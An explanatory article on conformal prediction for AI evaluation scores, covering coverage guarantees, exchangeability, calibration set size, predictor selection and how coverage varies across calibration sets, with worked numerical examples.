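# What conformal coverage guarantees say about AI evaluation scores when task difficulty varies

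## What are coverage, prediction intervals and exchangeability?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that puts a range around a prediction, with a stated chance that the range will contain the true outcome. It works with any prediction rule, however accurate. In AI evaluation, the outcome is usually a score. Suppose an evaluator has run a coding model on 400 tasks, scored each from 0 to 100, and has a rule that predicts the model's score from task features such as description length and the number of files involved. For a new task, the rule predicts 62. Before relying on the model for similar work, the evaluator wants to know how far from 62 the real score might fall, because a range of 55 to 69 would lead to a different decision than a range of 20 to 100.

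Evaluators already build prediction intervals. *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (2026) describes a system in which a tree-based model predicts the outcome of an evaluation and conformal prediction supplies an interval that should contain the true outcome 90% of the time. That 90% is an average over tasks, so such intervals can contain the true outcome on almost every easy task and miss it on half of the hard ones.

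### A range around a predicted score

Coverage is the probability that an interval contains the value it should contain. The evaluator decides in advance how large a probability of a miss to allow. This number is the miscoverage level, written α, and α = 0.1 gives a 90% interval. If X stands for the features of the new task, Y for the model's score on it and C(X) for the interval, the evaluator wants

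P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

An interval from 0 to 100 contains every possible score, so coverage alone doesn't make an interval informative. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) therefore distinguishes validity from efficiency. An interval method is valid if it reaches the stated coverage, and efficient if its intervals are usually narrow enough to be informative.

To set the width of the interval, the evaluator needs to know how large the rule's errors tend to be. Errors on the tasks used to fit the rule are misleadingly small, because the rule has already adjusted to those tasks. So the evaluator fits the rule on 300 of the 400 tasks and sets the width using the other 100, whose outcomes are also known. These 100 tasks are called the calibration set.

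Each calibration task then receives a nonconformity score, a number for how badly the outcome fits the prediction. The simplest choice is the absolute error, which is 17 if the rule predicted 62 and the model scored 45. Split conformal prediction, the version of the method that uses a separate calibration set, sorts the 100 errors and uses one of the largest as the margin on each side of a new prediction. If that error is 18 and the prediction for a new task is 62, the interval runs from 44 to 80. For a task with a prediction of 92, the same margin would reach 110, but the evaluator can cut the interval off at 100 without losing coverage because no score can be higher.

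These ideas all require choosing an evaluation unit, which is whatever counts as one data point: a run, an item, a task, a benchmark or a model. If the evaluator had run the model ten times on every task, there would be 4,000 runs but still only 400 tasks, and errors on runs of the same task tend to be similar. The repeated runs would be good evidence about the next run on a familiar task but would add much less information about an unfamiliar one. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to AI models that grade images and text, uses a smaller unit, a single graded item, and gives an interval for that item's true score.

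### The next score and the mean score

A prediction interval is meant to contain one future outcome, such as the model's score on the next task, while a confidence interval is meant to contain a fixed unknown quantity, such as the model's mean score over a whole population of tasks. The two can differ greatly in width even when they come from the same data. Shafer and Vovk retell an example from 1900, in which Emanuel Czuber's students drew balls with replacement from an urn holding six numbered balls and counted how often ball number 1 came up in every 100 draws. Their first 19 counts average 16.53. A rule that the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1935 uses these counts to give a 95% prediction interval for the twentieth, which is 10 to 23 in whole numbers. The twentieth count was 16. The standard 95% confidence interval for the mean, from the same 19 counts, is about 14.9 to 18.1.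 It contains the true mean of 100/6, or about 16.67, but only nine of the 19 counts. With more data, the confidence interval would keep shrinking towards a point, while the prediction interval would settle at a width that reflects how much single counts vary. Likewise, an evaluator who reports a mean score of 58, plus or minus 2, has not given a range for the score on the next task.

For both kinds of interval, the percentage describes the procedure rather than any single interval. Shafer and Vovk trace this reading to Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals for parameters in 1937. Before collecting any data, the evaluator can say that the procedure has a 90% chance of producing an interval that contains the next score. Once the evaluator has the interval for this particular task, 44 to 80, the 90% may no longer be a fair betting probability. Shafer and Vovk give an extreme example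 from classification, where a valid 95% method for predicting a set of possible labels sometimes returns an empty set, which is certain to be wrong, and sometimes the set of all labels, which is certain to be right. Similarly, for scores from 0 to 100, a procedure that returned the whole range for nine tasks in ten, picked at random, and an empty range for the tenth would have coverage of exactly 90%.

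Fisher's rule assumes that the data follow a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve. Czuber's counts were close to normal, but scores on AI tasks often are not, because many tasks end in complete success or complete failure and the scores pile up at both ends. Conformal prediction is distribution-free, which means that its guarantee holds whatever distribution the data have. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, add that the guarantee also holds for any fitted model and any sample size. A bad predictor makes large errors on the calibration set, which makes the intervals wide.

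The method grew out of machine learning in the late 1990s. In *Learning by Transduction*, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (1998) modified a standard classifier, the support-vector machine, so that each prediction came with a measure of the evidence for it, and tested it on handwritten 2s and 7s from US postal data. Early versions had to redo all their computations for each new example. In 2002 Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues avoided this in *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* by dividing the data into a "proper training set" and a calibration set. This is the split version that the evaluator above uses. They called the nonconformity score a "strangeness measure". The first book on the subject, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, followed in 2005. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) dates the surge of interest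 among statisticians and machine learning researchers to roughly the past ten years.

### Exchangeability

Conformal prediction makes one assumption about the data, which is that the calibration tasks and the new task are exchangeable. This means that their joint distribution is the same in every order. If you knew the 101 results (100 from calibration tasks and one from the new task) but not their order, every order would be equally likely, and the results themselves would give no clue about which one came from the new task. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeability is a weaker condition because it allows the data points to depend on each other.

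A random split of one benchmark satisfies exchangeability. Suppose an evaluator shuffles the benchmark's tasks, uses the first 100 for calibration and treats the next as new. The draws are not independent, because a task already in the calibration set cannot be drawn again, but the shuffle makes all orders equally likely. This is true for any selection of tasks, including one that mixes ten-minute bug fixes with week-long projects. A week-long project is as likely to land in any one calibration place as to be the next task, so exchangeability does not require tasks of equal difficulty. The coverage guarantee relies on the fact that, if no two errors are equal, the new task's error has the same 1 in 101 chance of taking each rank, from smallest to largest.

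Exchangeability fails when harder new tasks follow old ones. Suppose the evaluator calibrates on last year's tasks, and the next task comes from a batch written because models had mastered the old ones. If the rule predicts scores on the new batch less well, the largest errors will tend to come last, and an error from the new batch will exceed all 100 calibration errors far more often than once in 101 times. Benchmarks do change in this direction. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, added tasks with longer human completion times in its Time Horizon 1.1 update, according to *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The update also removed some flawed tasks. An evaluator who had calibrated on the earlier collection could not assume that the added tasks were exchangeable with it.

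### What it means for difficulty to vary

For coverage, "difficulty varies" means that prediction errors are larger on some tasks than on others. The evaluator's rule might usually be within 5 points on short, routine tasks and miss by 30 on long ones. A margin of 18 points on each side is then too wide for the routine tasks and too narrow for many of the long ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the constant-width interval a simple and natural choice, but far from ideal when the noise in the outcome depends on the features. They also warn that intervals can systematically cover too little in one subgroup and too much in another, even when the combined coverage is as stated.

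"Hard" here means that a task's score is hard to predict, not that the model is likely to fail. Suppose a model scores 100 points for passing a task and 0 for failing. Even the ideal prediction, 100p, where p is the model's true probability of passing, has a typical error (standard deviation) of 100 × √(p(1 − p)). That is 50 points for a task the model passes half the time, but only 14 points for one it passes 2% of the time. Scores are therefore easy to predict on tasks far beyond the model's ability and hardest to predict on tasks it passes about half the time. Which tasks are hardest to predict changes as models improve.

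Evaluators rarely know the size of the error in advance, so they sort tasks by something else, commonly the time a skilled person needs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on software tasks and then estimated the task length at which an AI model succeeds half of the time. Another measure is the share of earlier models that failed. Lee, Jung and Nam (2026), in *DARE*, define a software-repair task's difficulty as the number of AI agents that failed it divided by the number that attempted it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, they had complete results for 125 agent configurations, which they divided into earlier and later submissions. The two halves ranked the tasks in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.921, where 1 is perfect agreement), although absolute failure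 rates fell as agents improved. Failure shares are therefore useful for ranking tasks by difficulty, but a fixed label such as "80% of agents fail this" goes out of date because it depends on which agents attempted the task.

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, also accounts for how able each of those models is. It gives every model an ability θ and every task a difficulty b, and the chance of success depends on θ − b. A failure by a strong model is therefore stronger evidence that a task is hard than a failure by a weak one. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala et al., 2026) estimated b from the successes and failures of many models and compared it with human completion times on METR's tasks. Difficulty was closely correlated with the logarithm of completion time (R² = 0.81), and each additional unit of b corresponded to a task about 2.26 times as long.

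That agreement holds over a very wide range of task lengths, from single-step computer operations to research engineering, but human time can still be a poor guide to AI difficulty within parts of that range. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found the curve nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. An evaluator who separates five-minute tasks from twenty-minute ones may thus be separating tasks that are about equally hard for AI. Human time is also an imperfect guide in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop computer tasks grouped by estimated human time. Of the tasks above two hours, 76.3% were hard for agents, but so were 44.4% of those under 30 minutes, because of their demands on perception and interaction.

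To help set a prediction interval for the next task, a measure of difficulty must also be available before that task is scored. No earlier model has attempted a newly written task, so the share of earlier models that would fail it must be predicted. Lee and colleagues trained a model to do this from 151 features of the benchmark's own materials, including the reference solution. On benchmark sets not used in training, its predictions had rank correlations of 0.476 to 0.621 with the failure rates of real agents.

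## How does split conformal prediction guarantee coverage when the predictor is wrong?

Split conformal prediction gets its coverage guarantee by counting the possible positions of the new task's error in a sorted list of errors. It does not make a poor predictor more accurate.

### From calibration errors to an interval

Suppose the evaluator has a pool of tasks with known scores and wants an interval with coverage of at least 1 − α for the score on a new task. The steps are:

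1. Divide the pool at random into a fitting set and a calibration set of n tasks.
2. Fit a predictor f on the fitting set, by any method.
3. For each calibration task, compute the absolute error |Y − f(X)|.
4. Sort the n errors and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. The brackets mean "round up to a whole number". Call this error q.
5. For a new task with features X, report the interval from f(X) − q to f(X) + q.

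When the calibration set is so small that k is larger than n, there is no k-th smallest error, so *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) sets q to infinity.

Take a calibration set of 19 tasks with these errors, already sorted:

1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15, 16, 18, 19, 21, 23, 41.

For α = 0.1, k is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 23. If the rule predicts 62 for a new task, the interval runs from 39 to 85. Every new task gets the same 23-point margin on each side, unless the evaluator scales the errors by an estimate of difficulty.

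### The proof by ranks

The new task also has an error, which the evaluator cannot yet see. The interval contains the new score exactly when this error is no larger than q, so coverage is the probability of that event.

We can sort the new error together with the n calibration errors from smallest to largest, assuming for now that no two are equal. If the new error has rank k or lower among these n + 1 errors, at most k − 1 calibration errors are smaller, so it is below q and the interval contains the new score. If it has rank k + 1 or higher, at least k calibration errors are smaller, so it is above q and the interval does not contain the new score.

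Exchangeability now supplies the probabilities. The evaluator fitted the predictor before touching the calibration set, so the same fixed formula turns each task and its score into an error. If the n calibration tasks and the new task are exchangeable, their errors are too, and the new error is equally likely to have each of the n + 1 ranks. Since k of those ranks put the new score inside the interval,

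P(Y ∈ C(X)) = k/(n + 1) = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

With the 19 errors above, coverage is exactly 18/20, or 90%. This is an average over both calibration sets and new tasks, so coverage for any particular set of 19 may be higher or lower.

Rounding up adds less than 1 to k, so without ties coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Angelopoulos and colleagues credit this upper bound to Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*. The bound limits how far coverage can exceed its target. With 100 calibration tasks, a method with a 90% target covers at most 91% of the time.

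The formula uses n + 1 rather than n because the new task's error is ranked together with the n calibration errors. With 100 calibration tasks and a 90% target, a margin equal to the 90th smallest error covers exactly 90 of the calibration tasks, but the new error falls at or below it with probability 90/101, or 89.1%. The formula gives the 91st smallest error, which raises coverage to 90.1%. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the same correction as a stricter target on the calibration set. The evaluator picks the smallest margin that misses at most α − (1 − α)/n of the calibration scores, which here is 9.1% rather than 10%.

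Ties leave the lower bound intact, because a new error equal to q still counts as covered, but they can raise coverage well above the upper bound. This matters for pass-or-fail tasks. Suppose a rule predicts either 0 or 100, so every error is 0 or 100, and the evaluator has 100 independent calibration tasks. If the rule is wrong on 20% of tasks, the 91st smallest error will almost always be 100, so the interval is the whole range and coverage is close to 100%. If the rule is wrong on 5% of tasks, the 91st smallest error will usually be 0, so the interval contains only the predicted score and coverage is about 95%. A randomised version of the method, which Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe, avoids this excess coverage.

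The argument does not depend on the predictor's accuracy or the distribution of the scores. The calibration tasks and the new task must be exchangeable, but the fitting tasks can come from somewhere else, as long as they are independent of the rest. An evaluator could fit the rule on an old benchmark and calibrate it on tasks from a new one. If the rule transfers badly, the intervals will be wide, but they will still cover the next task from the new benchmark 90% of the time.

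Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, state the argument more generally. They start from an unordered "bag" of all n + 1 data points, including the new one, and derive the guarantee for any symmetric way of scoring them. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* presents the method as a test of exchangeability. For each candidate score y, the evaluator tests whether the new task would look out of place among the calibration tasks if its score were y. The p-value is the share of the n + 1 errors at least as large as the new task's error would be, and the interval contains every y with a p-value above α.

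In the example with 19 errors and a prediction of 62, a candidate score of 80 would mean an error of 18. Five calibration errors are at least that large, so the p-value is (5 + 1)/20 = 0.30, which is above α, and the interval includes 80. A candidate score of 90 would mean an error of 28. Only one calibration error is at least that large, so the p-value is 2/20 = 0.10, which is not above α, and the interval excludes 90.

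### The smallest usable calibration set

The interval is finite only if k ≤ n, which means n ≥ (1 − α)/α. A 90% interval therefore needs at least 9 calibration tasks, a 95% interval at least 19, and a 99% interval at least 99.

Choosing the margin differently would not solve this problem. With eight calibration tasks, the new error has a 1/9 chance (11.1%) of being the largest of the nine, so even a margin equal to the largest calibration error would miss too often for a 90% interval. The only margin that guarantees 90% coverage is infinite, which for scores from 0 to 100 means reporting the whole range. The table gives the rank of the error that sets the margin, and the resulting coverage when there are no ties.

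| Calibration tasks | 90% interval: rank | Coverage | 95% interval: rank | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none (infinite margin) | 100% | none (infinite margin) | 100% |
| 9 | 9th | 90.0% | none (infinite margin) | 100% |
| 18 | 18th | 94.7% | none (infinite margin) | 100% |
| 19 | 18th | 90.0% | 19th | 95.0% |
| 50 | 46th | 90.2% | 49th | 96.1% |
| 100 | 91st | 90.1% | 96th | 95.0% |

With 9 to 18 calibration tasks, the largest error alone determines the width of a 90% interval, so one unusually large error can make every interval very wide. In the list of 19 errors above, the largest is 41 and the next is 23. If an evaluator had only 18 of those tasks, including the one with the error of 41, the intervals would be 82 points wide instead of 46.

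### A good predictor and one that always answers 50

Now take the same 19 calibration tasks and replace the fitted rule with one that answers 50 every time, whatever the task. Its errors are the distances of the 19 scores from 50. Suppose these are:

3, 5, 8, 11, 14, 17, 20, 22, 25, 27, 30, 32, 35, 37, 39, 42, 44, 46, 49.

The 18th smallest is 46, so every new task gets an interval from 4 to 96. The same proof applies, so this rule's coverage is also exactly 18/20. But its intervals are 92 points wide, twice as wide as the fitted rule's, and would hardly help anyone decide whether to rely on the model. The evaluator therefore has to compare predictors by the widths of their intervals.

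Most real predictors fall between these two. Statisticians call a model misspecified when it cannot express the true relation, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve. The textbook prediction interval for linear regression assumes that the average score is a linear function of the features, with normally distributed noise of constant size. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* points out that, under these assumptions, the interval has exactly the stated coverage at every value of the features, which is a stronger guarantee than conformal prediction gives. The textbook derivation guarantees nothing if the assumptions are false, but an evaluator who uses the same straight line in split conformal prediction keeps the average coverage whether or not they hold.

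Conformal intervals need not be much wider than intervals that rely on the model's assumptions. Lei and colleagues show that when the standard assumptions hold, the conformal band keeps the good large-sample behaviour of the underlying estimator. According to Barber and colleagues, the same work shows that in some settings, with enough data, the interval becomes no wider than the best possible one. Knowing the true distribution would improve only efficiency. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* proves that, among all methods with valid coverage for every exchangeable distribution, the most efficient on average is a conformal method. Its nonconformity score is the inverse of the conditional density, so the score is high when an outcome is unlikely given the features.

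A wrong predictor can also put all the misses on one side. If it nearly always overestimates the model's scores, nearly all the misses will be scores below the interval. The guarantee permits this because it counts misses in both directions together. An evaluator who worries mainly about underestimating a dangerous capability may want a separate limit for each side. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a version that keeps the sign of each error and sets the upper and lower margins separately, each with a miss probability of at most α/2. For a 90% interval, this raises the smallest usable calibration set from 9 tasks to 19.

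### Full conformal prediction

Splitting the data leaves fewer tasks for fitting the predictor and fewer for setting the width. Full conformal prediction uses every task for both. The evaluator gives the new task a trial score, say 70, adds it to the data, refits the predictor on everything and computes all n + 1 errors. If the new task's error is no larger than the k-th smallest of these errors, the evaluator includes 70 in the prediction set. The evaluator repeats this for every other possible score.

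The errors are comparable because the new task has influenced the fit in the same way as the others. But the method can require a lot of computing, so split conformal prediction is more common in practice. For whole-number scores from 0 to 100, the method requires 101 refits for each new task.

The usual proof also requires a fitting method that ignores the order of the data. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* shows that the evaluator could still get valid coverage without this requirement by comparing all (n + 1)! orderings of the data, but this is computationally infeasible for any realistic n.

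### Choosing the predictor on the calibration data

The rank argument fails if the calibration errors influence the choice of predictor or nonconformity score. Suppose an evaluator tries 200 predictors on the same calibration set and keeps the one with the narrowest intervals. That predictor was probably chosen partly because its errors happened to be small on these particular tasks. The new task did not affect the choice, so its error is more likely to rank among the largest than if the predictor had been fixed in advance. As Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024) explain in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, the selection treats the new point differently from the calibration points, so the points are no longer exchangeable afterward.

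Coverage can fall well below the target when the calibration set is small. Liang and colleagues simulated four kinds of data and each time picked the candidate model with the narrowest intervals. They rescaled errors by an estimate of the noise and set a coverage target of 90%. With 100 calibration points, coverage was about 89% with two candidates and between 80% and 85% with 1,600, depending on the kind of data. With 200 candidates, coverage was between 78% and 81% with 50 calibration points and about 88% with 600. On real data about protein structure, with 400 candidates and 500 calibration points, coverage was 88.1%.

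There is a limit to the damage if the data points are independent. For M candidates, a bound due to Yang and Kuchibhotla, which Liang and colleagues quote, implies coverage of at least

1 − α − (√(½ log 2M) + ⅓)/√n.

For 200 candidates and a 90% target, this bound guarantees 69% coverage with 100 calibration tasks and 88% with 10,000. The bound depends on the number of candidates only through the square root of a logarithm, so the size of the calibration set matters far more. Few AI evaluations have close to 10,000 tasks, and at realistic sizes the bound is too weak to give much assurance.

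The simplest remedy is to split the calibration set again, choosing the predictor on one part and setting the margin on the other. This restores the guarantee but leaves fewer tasks for each step. Liang and colleagues avoid the extra split by borrowing from full conformal prediction: they include the new point, with a trial score, when choosing between predictors. For absolute errors, the result is easy to compute. The evaluator selects a predictor, finds its margin q, and also keeps every other predictor whose (k − 1)-th smallest error is at most q. The prediction set is the union of the intervals that extend q on either side of each of these predictors' answers. On the protein data, this approach, applied to a different nonconformity score, brought coverage back to 89.9%, with an average width of 14.18, compared with 14.44 for the extra split and 13.56 for the uncorrected choice.

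Discarding calibration tasks can do the same harm. If an evaluator inspects the tasks with the largest errors and removes those they judge flawed, the margin shrinks, but the next task may have the same kind of flaw. A check for flaws is harmless if the evaluator applies it to every task, including new ones, without looking at the errors.

An evaluator with several valid methods can do even worse by reporting whichever interval is narrowest for each new task. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. For every new point, one method chosen at random returns the empty set, and all the others return the set of all possible outcomes. With ten methods, each has exactly 90% coverage, but someone who always picks the smallest set gets the empty one, which never covers the outcome.

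One safe correction is to run each of the ten methods at 99%, so that their chances of a miss add up to no more than 10%. Hegazy and colleagues show that a lower level is enough if the choice is partly random. Picking at random among the five narrowest of the ten intervals at most doubles the chance of a miss, so 95% intervals still give at least 90% coverage after the choice.

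## Over what is the stated 90% averaged?

If the evaluator fixes the predictor in advance, the stated 90% coverage holds, but only as an average over two random draws, the calibration set and the next task. This average can be pictured using a table with a row for every calibration set that might have been drawn and a column for every task that might come next. Each cell records whether the interval from that calibration set contains that task's score. Marginal coverage is the share of cells where it does, with each cell weighted by the probability of its row and column.

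A real evaluator draws one calibration set, computes one margin and applies it to perhaps hundreds of tasks, so only one row matters. The share of hits in that row is the calibration-conditional coverage, which much of the literature calls "training-conditional". If D stands for the calibration set,

P(Y ∈ C(X)) = E[P(Y ∈ C(X) | D)],

where E means the average over calibration sets. The guarantee concerns only this average. Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, describe the worst case it allows: 90% of data sets give intervals that always contain the outcome, and the other 10% give intervals that never do. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, make the same point about a company that buys one expensive data set and builds a detection system on it. The marginal guarantee tells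 the company that such systems work on average for different users with different data sets, which is little help to a user whose own data set is unlucky.

### How coverage varies between calibration sets

Split conformal prediction avoids this worst case if the tasks are independent draws from one distribution. We can then work out exactly how coverage varies from one calibration set to another, again assuming that no two errors are equal.

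Give each error a percentile, meaning the share of all possible tasks with a smaller error. The interval covers a new task when the task's error is no larger than the margin q, so coverage is simply the percentile of q. The percentile of a randomly drawn error is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Since q is the k-th smallest of n calibration errors, coverage behaves like the k-th smallest of n independent random numbers between 0 and 1. For that number to land near a value c, one of the n numbers must land near c, k − 1 must land below it and n − k above it. This gives the density

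n! / ((k − 1)! (n − k)!) × c^(k − 1) × (1 − c)^(n − k),

which statisticians call the Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Its mean is k/(n + 1), the same figure that the rank argument gave. When (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number, its standard deviation is √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)), and otherwise it is very close to that.

For a 90% interval, the distribution gives these figures:

| Calibration tasks | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Range for the middle 90% of calibration sets | Calibration sets with coverage below 85% |
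|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 90.0% | 6.5 points | 77% to 98% | 20% |
| 100 | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 85% to 94% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | 88% to 92% | almost none |

If many evaluators each calibrated on their own 19 tasks, one in five would get intervals that cover less than 85% of future tasks, and one in twelve would get intervals that cover less than 80%. They couldn't detect this from the calibration data, because the 18th smallest of 19 errors always covers 18 of the 19 calibration tasks. With 30 calibration points, the chance of coverage below 85% is about 15%, and the chance of coverage below 80% is about 4%, according to *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026). With 100 tasks, coverage is typically within about 3 points of the target, and with 1,000 within about 1 point. Halving the spread in coverage takes roughly four times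 as many tasks.

The predictor does not appear anywhere in this calculation, so a better one does not protect against an unlucky calibration set.

The number of calibration tasks an evaluator needs depends on how close to 90% the coverage must be. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 for most purposes. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, tabulates exact sizes. For a 95% chance that coverage lies within 5 points of 90%, an evaluator needs 128 calibration tasks, compared with 3,448 for within 1 point and 13,821 for within half a point. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, which is enough for the 5-point margin but not for the other two.

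*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows the variation on real data. Vovk made eight random splits of 4,601 emails labelled as spam or not, each with 999 calibration emails and 1,000 test emails, and allowed a 5% miss rate. The observed miss rates ranged from 4.1% to 7.7%. Part of that range comes from the limited size of the test sets. Vovk also notes that other random splits usually gave fewer misses than these eight.

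### When the Beta distribution does not apply

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, with ties, coverage is at least as high as the Beta distribution implies. Dependence between tasks is a problem, however, even when the tasks are exchangeable. If a benchmark of exactly 101 tasks is shuffled and the first 100 are used for calibration, those 100 determine which task remains. The interval either covers that task or does not, so calibration-conditional coverage is 0% or 100%, although marginal coverage is still 90.1%.

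Coverage also varies more when calibration tasks come in clusters. Suppose 100 calibration tasks come from ten code repositories, ten from each. In the extreme case, all tasks from one repository have the same error, so the 91st smallest error is the largest of only ten distinct errors. For a task from a new repository, coverage then follows a Beta(10, 1) distribution, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points instead of 3. Real clusters are less extreme, but an evaluator who treats every task as independent will still overstate how close coverage stays to 90%. Ramos and colleagues treat clustering as one of several departures from the Beta distribution and bound the loss of coverage by the distance between the actual distribution and the Beta.

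### Choosing a stricter miscoverage level

An evaluator may want more than a good average, for instance coverage of at least 90% for 95% of the calibration sets that could have come up. Vovk proved a simple bound that helps here. For independent data and any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set,

calibration-conditional coverage ≥ 1 − α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

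With δ = 0.05 and a nominal 90% interval, this guarantees coverage of at least 77.8% with 100 calibration tasks and 86.1% with 1,000. The bound is easy to compute but loose, since the Beta distribution gives 84.8% and 88.4%. Duchi, in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, derives a bound whose margin below the nominal 90% shrinks in proportion to √(α(1 − α)/n). It gives 87.2% with 1,000 tasks, but with 100 tasks it is no better than Vovk's.

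To apply the bound, the evaluator subtracts the square-root term from α and runs split conformal prediction at this stricter level. With 1,000 calibration tasks, α drops from 0.1 to 0.061. With 100 tasks, the term is 0.122, which is larger than the original α, so the method gives no usable interval.

Vovk also gives an exact version, which needs far fewer tasks. An error is "large" here if it is among the largest 10% of errors over all possible tasks. Coverage falls below 90% only when the margin q is not large, which requires at most n − k of the calibration errors to be large. The number of large calibration errors follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. The evaluator therefore picks the smallest k for which n − k or fewer large errors is unlikely enough.

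With 100 calibration tasks, the chance of at most five large errors is 5.8%, which is slightly too high, and the chance of at most four is 2.4%. The evaluator therefore needs n − k = 4 and uses the 96th smallest error instead of the 91st. The standard method at α = 0.05 uses the same error, so an evaluator with 100 tasks who wants to be 95% sure of 90% coverage can run it at that level. With 1,000 tasks, the nominal level only has to rise to about 91.5%, which means using the 916th smallest error instead of the 901st.

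With fewer than 29 tasks, no finite margin is enough, because even the largest calibration error is too small more than 5% of the time (0.9^28 is 5.2%, and 0.9^29 is 4.7%). The ordinary 90% guarantee needs only nine tasks. Bian and Barber trace this kind of two-part guarantee to work on "tolerance limits" by Samuel Wilks and Abraham Wald in the early 1940s.

Small calibration sets are common when data are expensive. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) consider models that replace costly engineering simulations. Engineers using these models want separate error estimates for each region of an aircraft, but may have few data points in some regions. They argue that the marginal guarantee provides little information about a single predictor in this setting, and propose a guarantee about that predictor's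 coverage instead. An evaluator who calibrates separately within groups of tasks faces the same shortage of data.

In *Conformal Tradeoffs*, Zwart (2026) automates the exact calculation for problems with two possible labels, choosing the least strict level that meets the user's request. Zwart also recommends fixing the margin and then auditing it on tasks that were not used to choose it, so that the evaluator can estimate the coverage given by the calibration set in use. If intervals cover 84 of 100 audit tasks, for example, the standard 95% confidence interval for their true coverage runs from about 75% to 91%. A small audit can detect a very unlucky calibration set, but it cannot distinguish 88% coverage from 90%.

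### Methods without this protection

Vovk's bound applies only to split conformal prediction. Once the evaluator has fitted the predictor, the calibration errors are independent, so their ranking stabilizes as the calibration set grows. In full conformal prediction, every task helps fit the predictor that produces the other tasks' errors, so the errors are not independent.

Bian and Barber prove that full conformal prediction with continuous features can come close to the worst case. With a fitting method they construct, and given enough data, coverage is almost zero for nearly a share α of data sets. The same holds for the jackknife+, which refits the predictor once for each task, leaving that task out, and uses the resulting errors to set the interval. CV+ is a related method that needs less computation because it leaves out whole groups of tasks at a time. If the groups are large, it has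 a bound of Vovk's type, but only at about twice the nominal miss rate, so a nominal 90% interval is guaranteed only roughly 80% coverage.

Bian and Barber call the deliberately strange fitting methods in these proofs "extremely unrealistic", so they also simulated an ordinary linear method, ridge regression with almost no penalty, on 500 data points. With 125, 250 or 1,000 features, the miss rates of full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ stayed close to 10% from one data set to the next. With 500 features, the miss rates varied widely and were well above 10% in a large share of the 200 trials. When there are about as many features as data points, small changes in the data produce very different predictions.

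Liang and Barber (2023), in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, later proved that stability is enough to control training-conditional coverage for both methods. A fitting method is stable if its predictions hardly change when a modest number of training points are removed or replaced. They note that most modern fitting methods are too complex for anyone to prove stable, and that no test can certify stability from data without further assumptions. An evaluator who wants assurance about one particular calibration set is therefore safer with a split, even though it uses up tasks.

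### Many tasks judged with one calibration set

If the margin from one calibration set is too small, it is too small for every new task, so misses tend to come together. Marques's proof gives the size of the effect. With 19 calibration tasks, the chance of missing the first new task is 2/20, or 10%. After that miss, the chance of missing the second is 3/21, or 14.3%, and after two misses in a row, the chance of a third is 4/22, or 18.2%. The chance rises because each miss is evidence that the shared margin is too small, not because the new tasks influence each other.

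Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between two new tasks is exactly 1/(n + 2). With 100 calibration tasks this is under 1%, but its effect adds up over a large batch. Suppose an evaluator uses those 100 tasks to make intervals for 400 new ones. The share of new tasks covered has a standard deviation of 3.3 points, compared with 1.5 points if misses were independent. Observed coverage of 86% is therefore unremarkable, though it would look like strong evidence that the new tasks differ from the old to someone who assumed independence.

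Statistical tests that assume independence can be badly wrong for this reason. Fisher's combination test pools p-values from many tests into one overall test, and an evaluator might use it to check whether a batch of new tasks resembles the calibration tasks. Bates and colleagues calculate that, for large samples with three new points per calibration point, the test has a false alarm rate of 20.5% when it is meant to have a rate of 5%. The rate approaches 50% as the batch grows relative to the calibration set.

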